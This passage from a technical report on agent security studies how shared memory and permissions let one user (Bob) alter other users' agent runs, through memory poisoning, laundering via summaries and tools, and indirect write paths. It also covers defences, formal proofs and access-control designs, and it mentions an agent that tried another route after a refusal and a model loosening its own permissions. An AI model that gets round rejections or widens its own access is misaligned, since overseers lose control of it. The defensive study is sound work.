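| SAFE-Mem's labels | 14 days | 30 days | Carol misses a correction that may be right |
| Queue, with personal memory | 14 days | 30 days until Alice approves, then 14 | Alice may be slow or careless |

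A company can combine them by setting a floor under the refund limit, labelling what each person teaches the agent, and queueing anything that should apply to everyone.

### Can a paraphrase remove the label?

Agents constantly rewrite what they store, and a note can lose its label in the process. Louck calls this laundering and tested three forms of it on eight models. The agent can summarise an untrusted text in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm each other. A defence that relied on recorded links between a note and its source let 47% of these attacks through, because a summary or a tool's reply could break or disguise the link. A stricter version, which refused any note of unclear origin, stopped the attacks that used summaries but still let through 74% of those that used a trusted tool.

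TMA-NM stopped all of them. The platform records what went into a note, rather than inferring the note's origin from its wording, and gives the note the lowest level among those inputs. The labels also survived in Mem0, a memory product that rewrites the text it stores. Attacks there succeeded in half of the undefended runs and in none of the 96 runs with TMA-NM.

The objection still partly applies when the agent acts, because the platform then has to identify which memory supplied the value in a tool call. In one of Louck's supporting studies, it did this by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A model could also assemble an account number from harmless-looking fragments.

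Inheritance can also label too much. If Bob asks the agent to remember a rule while a customer's email is open, a note based on both gets the email's level, and the agent can no longer use the rule even for Bob. SAFE-Mem avoids this by extracting the rule from Bob's own sentences, without showing the model the email.

### Do reviewers read what they approve?

Evidence from other approval systems is discouraging. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval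 may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Those prompts mostly interrupt people in the middle of other work, and they often show a bare command. Alice would review changes when it suited her and see the old and new text side by side. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks such comparisons among the most informative ways to present a decision. Alice would plausibly do better, then, but these studies did not observe anyone reviewing a queue of shared memories. A queue with 200 trivial entries would probably produce the same habits. Leaving formatting preferences in personal memory would shorten the queue.

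Software cannot yet take over this review. In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), people judged 133 proposed memories with potentially serious effects and found none that a system could safely have approved on its own. Jiang and colleagues let language models make the decisions in PerMIT and recorded no successful attacks, but the models rejected 3% to 34% of harmless requests. Even when PerMIT approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, because the main model never saw most of the planted text.

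The agent must also not be able to get around a rejection. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. If Alice rejects Bob's correction, the agent should not be able to put it in a different file that Carol's runs load.

### How much learning do strict rules prevent?

How much a memory rule reduces an agent's usefulness depends on whether it blocks a memory entirely or only some of its uses. Li and colleagues tested a strict version of TMA-NM that withheld everything derived from outside material. It stopped attacks about as well as SAFE-Mem, but on GPT-5.6-terra the agent could recall only 9.6% of what users had asked it to remember, because most of those requests came with a document or web page. Louck reports that TMA-NM does not reduce the agent's usefulness. The two results are compatible because Louck measured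 whether the agent could still carry out legitimate actions, not how much it remembered.

In the MINJA test, giving every user a separate memory prevented every attack but removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

PerMIT's experiment with shared knowledge gives an idea of how much a filter lowers performance when nobody is attacking. Groups of 90 agents collected advice on telecom support problems, and new agents then tried unseen tasks, scored from 0 to 1.

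| Model | No shared knowledge | Confirmed entries only | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

All three models improved most with unfiltered knowledge. With the filter, Kimi kept about 90% of the improvement and Sonnet kept 64%, while GLM-5 had little room to improve. These shares are rough because each condition had only 48 trials and the sets of entries differed in size as well as quality. Still, they suggest that strict rules can noticeably reduce how much an agent gains from learning. That loss is probably acceptable for a desk that pays out money, but it may not be for an agent that summarises meetings.

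### What the proofs cover

Two of these systems have guarantees that a computer has checked. Louck described TMA-NM in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and had a program examine every state that a small model of it could reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. The program examined 3,270 states and found none in which an untrusted memory caused an important action without confirmation or the user's authorisation. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand.

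The guarantee assumes that the platform records the origin of every text correctly and that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about PerMIT in the proof checker Lean, and these hold for runs of any length. According to the first, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, in which the user types the same things but the untrusted memories differ. If DT is the full record of what the system displayed for confirmation and what the reviewer decided, and B is the agent's behaviour, then

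DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

A hidden memory can therefore influence the agent only through something that appears in that record. Both theorems assume that PerMIT labels text by its true source, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully. The first also assumes that people mean what they confirm. A confirmation covers a value and a tool but isn't limited to a single use, so if Bob confirms a bank account for one customer's refund, the agent may use the same account for the next customer's refund.

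These proofs do not settle whether Bob can change Carol's runs. The computer-checked part of PerMIT covers a single user and assumes that whatever that user types can be trusted, while its rules for sharing rest on proofs that no computer has checked. Louck excludes memory that several agents share. Li and colleagues prove by hand that text from an outside document cannot count as more than a description unless a user endorses it, but their proof does not cover a second user.

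All these guarantees also depend on the platform correctly identifying who wrote what. The LangSmith Agent Builder flaw let callers falsify the stored identity. A memory system that took its labels from that identity could have recorded Bob's sentence as Alice's.

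## What a fine-grained authorisation model requires

Labels and approval queues rely on a record of who may change each part of the agent. A single "can edit" permission is too coarse, because the refund agent's behaviour also depends on its memory, tools, credentials and schedules. A finer model defines separate actions for each of these objects. It must also check combinations of permissions, since several that are harmless individually can together let Bob change what Carol's runs receive.

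### The objects and their actions

| Object | Actions | Who may perform them at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Run, run with overrides, clone, delete | Everyone may run it; Alice may do the rest |
| Definition and versions | Read, update, reactivate an old version | Alice |
| Shared memory | Read, propose a change, write, delete | Everyone may read and propose; Alice may write and delete |
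| Personal memory | Read, write, delete | Each person, for their own memory |
| Tools | Call, attach to the agent, change the tool itself | Everyone may call them through the agent; Alice may attach them; the IT department may change them |
| Credentials | Use through the agent, connect, remove | Everyone may use the payment key through the agent; the IT department may connect or remove it |
| Schedules | Create, change, delete | Alice |
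| Sharing settings | Read, grant, revoke | Alice |

Attaching a tool to an agent and changing the tool need separate permissions, because a change to a tool such as an order lookup affects every agent that uses it. Creating a schedule needs its own permission because whoever creates one chooses a message that will keep starting runs when they aren't there. Permission to change an agent's sharing settings must be separate from permission to edit its definition, so that an editor can't appoint other editors.

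The table contains 26 actions, so a company with 40 agents would have 1,040 permissions to decide on for each person. The company needs a way to derive most of them from a few facts.

### Storing the policy as relations

Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Each permission is a short record of the form `object#relation@user`, and a group can take the place of the user. The refund desk needs only a few records, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

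```
group:refund_desk#member@bob
group:refund_desk#member@carol
agent:refund#owner@alice
agent:refund#user@group:refund_desk#member
shared_memory:refund#parent@agent:refund
```

The parent record links the shared memory to its agent and gives nobody access by itself. Zanzibar combines such records with rules that apply to every object of a type. The company could write these:

| Permission | Who has it |
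|---|---|
| Edit an agent | Its recorded editors and its owner |
| Run an agent | Its recorded users and everyone who may edit it |
| Propose a change to shared memory | Everyone who may run the parent agent |
| Write shared memory | Everyone who may edit the parent agent |
| Change sharing settings | The agent's owner |

Suppose Bob asks to run the refund agent. No record lists him by name as a user of the agent, but one record lists any member of the refund desk group as a user. The server looks up the group's members, finds Bob among them and allows the run.

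Now suppose Bob asks to write to the shared memory. The rule for shared memory sends the server to the parent agent, where it looks for editors. There are no recorded editors, and the owner is Alice, so

Writers(shared memory) = Editors(refund agent) = ∅ ∪ {Alice} = {Alice}.

Bob is not in this set, so the server rejects his request. When Alice goes on holiday, she can add the record `agent:refund#editor@carol`. This lets Carol change the definition and the shared memory, but not the sharing settings. Deleting the record revokes both permissions.

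Administrators need to look at derived permissions as well as stored ones. No record in the example names a writer of the shared memory, so someone who read only the records would conclude that nobody can change it. Pang and colleagues therefore include a query, Expand, that follows the rules and returns everyone with a given permission. OpenFGA is an open-source system based on Google's design. Its *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes the reverse query, which lists the objects a person can reach through a given relation. If Bob leaves the department, that query finds every agent he may still edit.

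Relations of this kind don't limit amounts. The 50-euro limit still needs a check on each payment, such as ScopeGate's.

### A test for indirect edits

The relation policy correctly refuses Bob's request to write to the shared memory, but he can still ask the agent to write there under its own identity. An ordinary policy review would probably miss this because it checks each permission separately, and each one is reasonable. Bob should be able to run the agent, the agent should be able to save memories, and Carol's runs should load them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that authorising each action separately does not ensure that the combined result is authorised.

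To find such combinations, the company can draw its permissions as a graph with three kinds of edge:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| May write | A person or agent has permission to change a text |
| Is loaded into | The platform puts a text into somebody's runs |
| Acts as | A person or agent can get another identity to carry out operations |

Write u ⇝ x if a path of one or more edges leads from person u to text x. Let X(a) be the texts that the platform loads into several people's runs of agent a, meaning its definition and shared memory. The people who can change the agent's instructions for others are then

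W(a) = {u : u ⇝ x for some x ∈ X(a)}.

As with the earlier list of people who can write to loaded files, the edit right works only if W(a) ⊆ Edit(a), because anyone in W(a) without that right has an indirect write path. An email that Carol opens also enters her run, but it is not part of X(a) because it affects only that run unless the agent saves something from it.

For the refund desk, suppose the graph has these edges:

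| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | May write | Definition and shared memory |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | Act as | Refund agent |
| Refund agent | May write | Shared memory |
| Bob | Acts as | Maintenance agent |
| Maintenance agent | May write | Definition |
| Definition and shared memory | Are loaded into | Everyone's runs |

Bob can reach Carol's runs in two ways:

- Bob → refund agent → shared memory → Carol's runs
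- Bob → maintenance agent → definition → Carol's runs

Carol can reach Bob's runs through the refund agent and the shared memory, so W(a) is {Alice, Bob, Carol}, although only Alice has the edit right.

The company first removes the refund agent's permission to write to shared memory and lets it send Alice proposed changes instead. This closes Carol's only path, but Bob can still go through the maintenance agent. The company then makes the maintenance agent use its caller's permissions, which removes the edge from Bob to that agent's identity.

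| Person | Paths at the start | Without the refund agent's write permission | Without Bob's link to the maintenance agent as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Has the edit right | Has the edit right | Has the edit right |
| Bob | Two | One | None |
| Carol | One | None | None |

Bob's corrections can still reach Carol through the queue if Alice approves them. But if Alice had an agent review the queue with her permissions, the graph would need an edge from that agent to Alice, and Bob would have a path again. The graph omits personal memory because the server writes it with each user's own permission. If the refund agent could write everyone's personal memory under its own identity, Bob could get the agent to change Carol's.

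A computer can run this test by following the edges backwards from X(a), visiting each at most once. Finding all the edges is harder. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes several ways an agent comes to write to memory. The agent may be following an instruction in a message, or a standing instruction in its system prompt to save anything useful. The platform may also summarise a long conversation and store the summary when the context fills up or the session ends. An agent with no tool for saving memories can therefore still have a "may write" edge.

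*AgentFlow* (2026) derives part of such a graph from an agent's code, connecting prompts, memory, tools and agents. It can then find, for example, which prompts may influence a sensitive tool call. Code analysis won't show who belongs to the refund desk or which role a cloud provider gives the agent, so the company has to add those edges from its permission records.

The company also has to check for indirect access and influence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a graph in which an edge means that one source may access or influence another. Such a graph could correctly have no edge from Bob to the shared memory but still give him an indirect path to it, through one edge from Bob to the agent and another from the agent to the memory.

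A path shows only that an edit may be possible. The refund agent might refuse to save what Bob says, or the tool might accept only certain values. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses a similar graph of agents that write and read shared resources, and treats a path only as a reason to look more closely, because information may not flow along the whole path. False alarms are acceptable because the check takes little effort. Zhou and Zhang likewise recommend that evaluations examine the unauthorised effects a system leaves possible as well as what its agents did.

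### Why no general test can cover future permissions

The path test covers only current permissions, which can change when people add editors or create agents. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether any sequence of permitted changes could give someone a given right, which they called the safety question.

Their model stores rights in a table with a row for each person or program and a column for each object. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs basic operations, which can add or remove a right and create or destroy a row or column. On an agent platform, one command might be:

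```
command add_editor(x, y, agent)
  if owner in (x, agent)
  then enter editor into (y, agent)
end
```

The table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not contain it. Alice can always make Bob an editor, which would make the table unsafe by this definition, so Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving trusted people like her out of the analysis.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system of this kind. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the table of rights, and ownership links keep the rows in order. One right represents the symbol in each cell, and another marks the machine's current position and state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them, creating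 a new row when the machine needs more tape. A particular right appears exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every such system could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) identifies errors in two supporting arguments of the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. It also proves that the question remains undecidable when limited to one person, one object and one right, as in "Can Bob ever edit the refund agent?"

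The result concerns a general method for all systems, and restrictions can make the question answerable:

- If each command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm exists. But creating an agent and recording its creator as the owner takes two operations, so a normal agent platform does not meet this condition.
- If nobody can create new people, programs or objects, the question is also decidable, but in the worst case the known methods take exponential time.
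- The take-grant model, which researchers developed in response to the 1976 result, allows unlimited creation but only a few fixed rules for passing on rights. An algorithm can then answer the question in time proportional to the size of the graph. Those rules are too simple for many real policies.

A company can also accept a cautious answer. It ignores commands that remove rights, treats all the agents Bob might create as one extra object, and applies the remaining commands until they add no new rights. This process must end, because n people and objects and g kinds of right allow at most g × n² rights. The simplifications may add rights but cannot hide any, because no command requires a right to be absent. If Bob still cannot edit the refund agent at the end, no sequence of the original commands would let him.

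If only owners can add editors, Bob gains no new permissions, because he owns the agents he creates but not the refund agent. If every editor could add editors, and Carol had the edit right while Alice was away, the process would make Bob an editor too. The company would then have to either trust Carol not to add him or let only owners add editors. It should also run the path test on the expanded permissions, because a broad default role, like the one in AgentCore, could let an agent that Bob creates write to the refund agent's memory.

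*SoK* (2025) also uses a Turing machine, but to prove a different result, that no method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt something outside a fixed set of permissions. The path test does not need such a prediction because it considers what the permissions allow, and the server can refuse a forbidden action even if no one foresaw it.

### Where to check and whose authority to use

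A correct policy helps only where something enforces it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can act and compares them with eight arrangements of security controls. A gateway in front of the agent checks only the tool calls that pass through it. When the agent's own process writes a file directly, only controls in the operating system's kernel check the write, and they detect almost every operation but not its content. The paper tested only four of the 15 routes experimentally, including direct file writes, and assessed the others by analysing the designs.

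An agent that keeps AGENTS.md as a local file could change it by this route, so writes to storage also need a check. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sets conditions for every proposed memory write. The user must own the memory, and its sensitivity, scope and lifetime must stay within set limits. The text must also already be in the form that the platform's cleaning step would produce.

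This rule alone would not stop Bob. The permitted scope depends on the agent and the policy profile, so Bob could own a memory that applies to the whole refund desk unless his profile forbids it. The company should add a condition for a memory m that user u wants agent a to save:

scope(m) ⊆ {u} ∨ CanEdit(u, a).

Bob could then save notes for his own runs, but only an editor could save notes for other people's.

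To apply this condition, the store has to be able to trace the write to Bob, even if his request passed through several agents. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) converts the initiating user's permissions into capabilities that, like CAPMAS's tokens, can only become narrower as agents pass them on. Each capability limits the purpose, the operations, the destinations for data and how many times agents can delegate further. If the refund agent called the maintenance agent during Bob's run, the maintenance agent would receive a capability that does not include editing.

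In tests with injected instructions, two open models attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the data leakage rate fell from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed every task. Permissions alone therefore did not stop all the leaks, and Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining them with checks on outgoing content.

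The server should refuse any request that no rule permits, including requests for objects added after the policy was written. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) controls what an agent can reach in applications and on web pages, but it departs from this default for page elements. An element stays visible to the agent unless somebody has linked it to a protected resource. Sharma and Grossman chose this because most elements, such as logos and headings, need no protection, but it means that a new sensitive element starts out exposed.

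### Withdrawing access and undoing changes

Suppose Alice removes Bob from the refund desk and then adds notes about a suspected fraud to the shared memory. A server using an old copy of the permissions could still let Bob read the new notes. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. To prevent it, Zanzibar issues a token with each new version of a text, and later checks must use permissions at least as recent as that token. The server can still use a nearby copy of the permissions if it is recent enough.

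Temporary permissions should also end when the work that required them is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests this with coding agents. In one example, the agent may edit an additional file until the tests pass, then the system, PORTICO, withdraws that permission. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse permissions after they had ended, while a version with the same permissions but no withdrawal allowed all ten. These are small, controlled tests of a fixed rule, so they mainly confirm that the implementation works. If several operations run at once, the server must check the permission again immediately before each one takes effect, or an operation it has already approved could finish after the permission has ended.

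Deleting one record does not always remove access. VERA, Zhou and Zhang's design for delegation between agents, preserves access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains. This is sensible if Bob belongs to two departments that both use the agent, but Alice should query his permissions again after removing him from one.

Everything Bob has already saved stays in place after the company withdraws his permissions. The company therefore needs to save versions of both the agent's definition and the shared memory, and be able to restore them. Restoring the whole memory to last month's version would also remove Carol's approved corrections, so each entry should have its own history.

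To find the entries that came from Bob, Alice needs a log that names him, not just the refund agent that wrote to shared memory. A useful log entry names the user who caused the change, the agent and the identity it used, and anyone who approved the change. It also includes the old and new text and a link to the conversation where the change began. According to LangChain, Fleet's traces record the user, the credentials the agent used, and each step it took.

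### How existing systems compare

Fleet, AC4A and Agenra, a policy language for agents, each meet some of these requirements. They differ most in what a permission can describe.

Fleet's sharing levels cover individual agents, while tags let administrators write policies for individual tool servers and built-in integrations such as Gmail. Access to a tool depends on four conditions. G means that the workspace has enabled the integration, and it is always true for servers that users have added. D means that a policy denies access, R that the user's role grants it, and A that a policy allows it. Fleet permits access if

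G ∧ ¬D ∧ (R ∨ A).

Bob's role could therefore include no tools, while a policy allows him to use servers tagged "refunds". The tags apply to a whole server or integration, so they can't distinguish a 50-euro refund from a 500-euro one.

AC4A describes resources more precisely, as a hierarchy that each application defines. A permission consists of a resource and an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a request, AC4A determines which resources the request needs and subtracts those the agent has permission to use. It allows the request only if nothing remains. For the refund desk, the resources could include `Agent(refund)::Memory(shared)` and `Agent(refund)::Memory(bob)`. If Bob had permission to write only to the second, AC4A would reject a request from him to change the shared memory.

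A permission for a parent in this hierarchy covers everything below it, including resource types the application adds later. If the company gave Carol permission to write `Agent(refund)` and later placed sharing settings under it, she could change those settings too. Sharing settings should therefore have their own hierarchy.

Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A in a tic-tac-toe game and in a flight-booking task with Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests on purpose and report demonstrations, not success rates over many tasks. AC4A also has no direct way to limit a purchase to 200 dollars. The application would have to define purchases below that amount as a separate resource type, and the refund limit would need the same workaround.

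*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) can limit both the values in a call and the number of times an agent may make it. Every action must be allowed under both the user's list and a separate list for the application. An approval applies to one exact call and works only once, which suits the queue for shared memory.

Limits on the number of uses make policies hard to change, because widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow an action the policy was supposed to prevent. In one example, a policy lists permission to delete B once, followed by permission to delete A once, so the agent can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either A or B. When the agent deletes A, Agenra uses up the widened permission because it comes first in the list, and the agent can no longer delete B. It could, however, delete A a second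 time.

No fixed rule for choosing between overlapping permissions avoids this problem completely. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used only once. If the agent requests A first, the system must use up one of the permissions without knowing whether the next request will be for B or C.

Agenra checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 revisions they had written. It approved all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. It also approved a change from a real application that raised a message limit from five to ten. Proofs in Lean support these checks, but they assume that calls happen one at a time and that tools return the same results under both policies. The proofs also rely on the Python code that connects Agenra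 to the tools.

A revision can preserve every old task and still be unsafe. When the researchers raised the limit on sending a report, every existing task still worked, but the agent could send the report twice with a second approval. A company would therefore need to check that old tasks still work and also run the path test. Agenra's analysis covers a single task that begins with an empty record, whereas Bob's correction affects Carol in a later task.

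| Requirement | Fleet | AC4A | Agenra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for one object | Agents and tagged tools | Any resource the application defines | Any resource the policy names |
| Limit on an amount | Not with tags | Only through a separate resource type | Yes |
| End of a permission | When somebody revokes it | When somebody removes it | After a set number of uses, if the policy has a limit |
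| Record of actions | User, agent, credentials and steps | Permissions granted, removed and used | Permitted calls and the source of their inputs |

### What fine-grained control costs

A fine-grained model requires someone to keep its policy accurate. Sharma and Grossman regard this as AC4A's main practical limitation, because a developer must specify which resources each operation uses and update the list when the application changes. A mistake can block legitimate work or leave a resource unprotected. The relation policy takes less work to maintain because its rules apply to every agent, which also avoids separate roles for each one. For 40 agents with one owner and one group each, people would maintain 80 records plus the group memberships, and the platform could create the parent records itself.

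The checks add little delay. Zanzibar stores more than two trillion permission records and answers over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, 30 checks made one after another would add 0.3 seconds to a run. DelegateGuard takes microseconds per decision, but it doesn't have to query a global database. Agenra takes about a tenth of a second to check a policy revision, but users don't have to wait for that. The delay they will notice comes from waiting for a person to approve a request.

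More detailed permissions can also mean more approval requests, and so more of the careless approval seen in other systems. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that permissions accumulate because people rarely withdraw those they granted to meet a deadline. Showing the agent fewer options may reduce refused requests. In a small test by Santos-Grueiro, agents made 67 forbidden proposals when they saw only the actions currently open to them, compared with 84 when they saw a wider set. PORTICO blocked every forbidden proposal in both cases.

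If a company lets a language model write the policy, the model might loosen its own limits. AC4A offers several degrees of automation. The agent can ask the user for a permission or look for another approach. A model can also draft the permission for the user to approve, or add it without asking. Sharma and Grossman call the last mode YOLO and say it provides no security beyond a log. An attacker who controlled what the model read could get it to grant any permission the attack required.

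Pincer tries to avoid this by giving the decision to a separate model that learns from the user's past requests and approvals. This model does not read the files and web pages the agent has seen. Before it considers a request, Pincer replaces parts such as unfamiliar file names with meaningless codes, so that an attacker can't hide a persuasive message in them. Another model may inspect the content of a requested file, but it can only turn an approval into a refusal. Rathee and colleagues report that Pincer was more secure than the alternatives they tested, using synthetic records of people working with agents over several days.

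Pincer assumes that the user is trustworthy and makes safe decisions. That suits a personal coding agent, but the refund agent's users include Bob. If the separate model learned from his approvals that corrections about return periods are routine, it might allow them for everyone. The company should let the model learn rules for shared memory only from people with the edit right. It should also include the learned policy in the permission graph, because Bob has another path to Carol's runs if the refund agent can change that policy.
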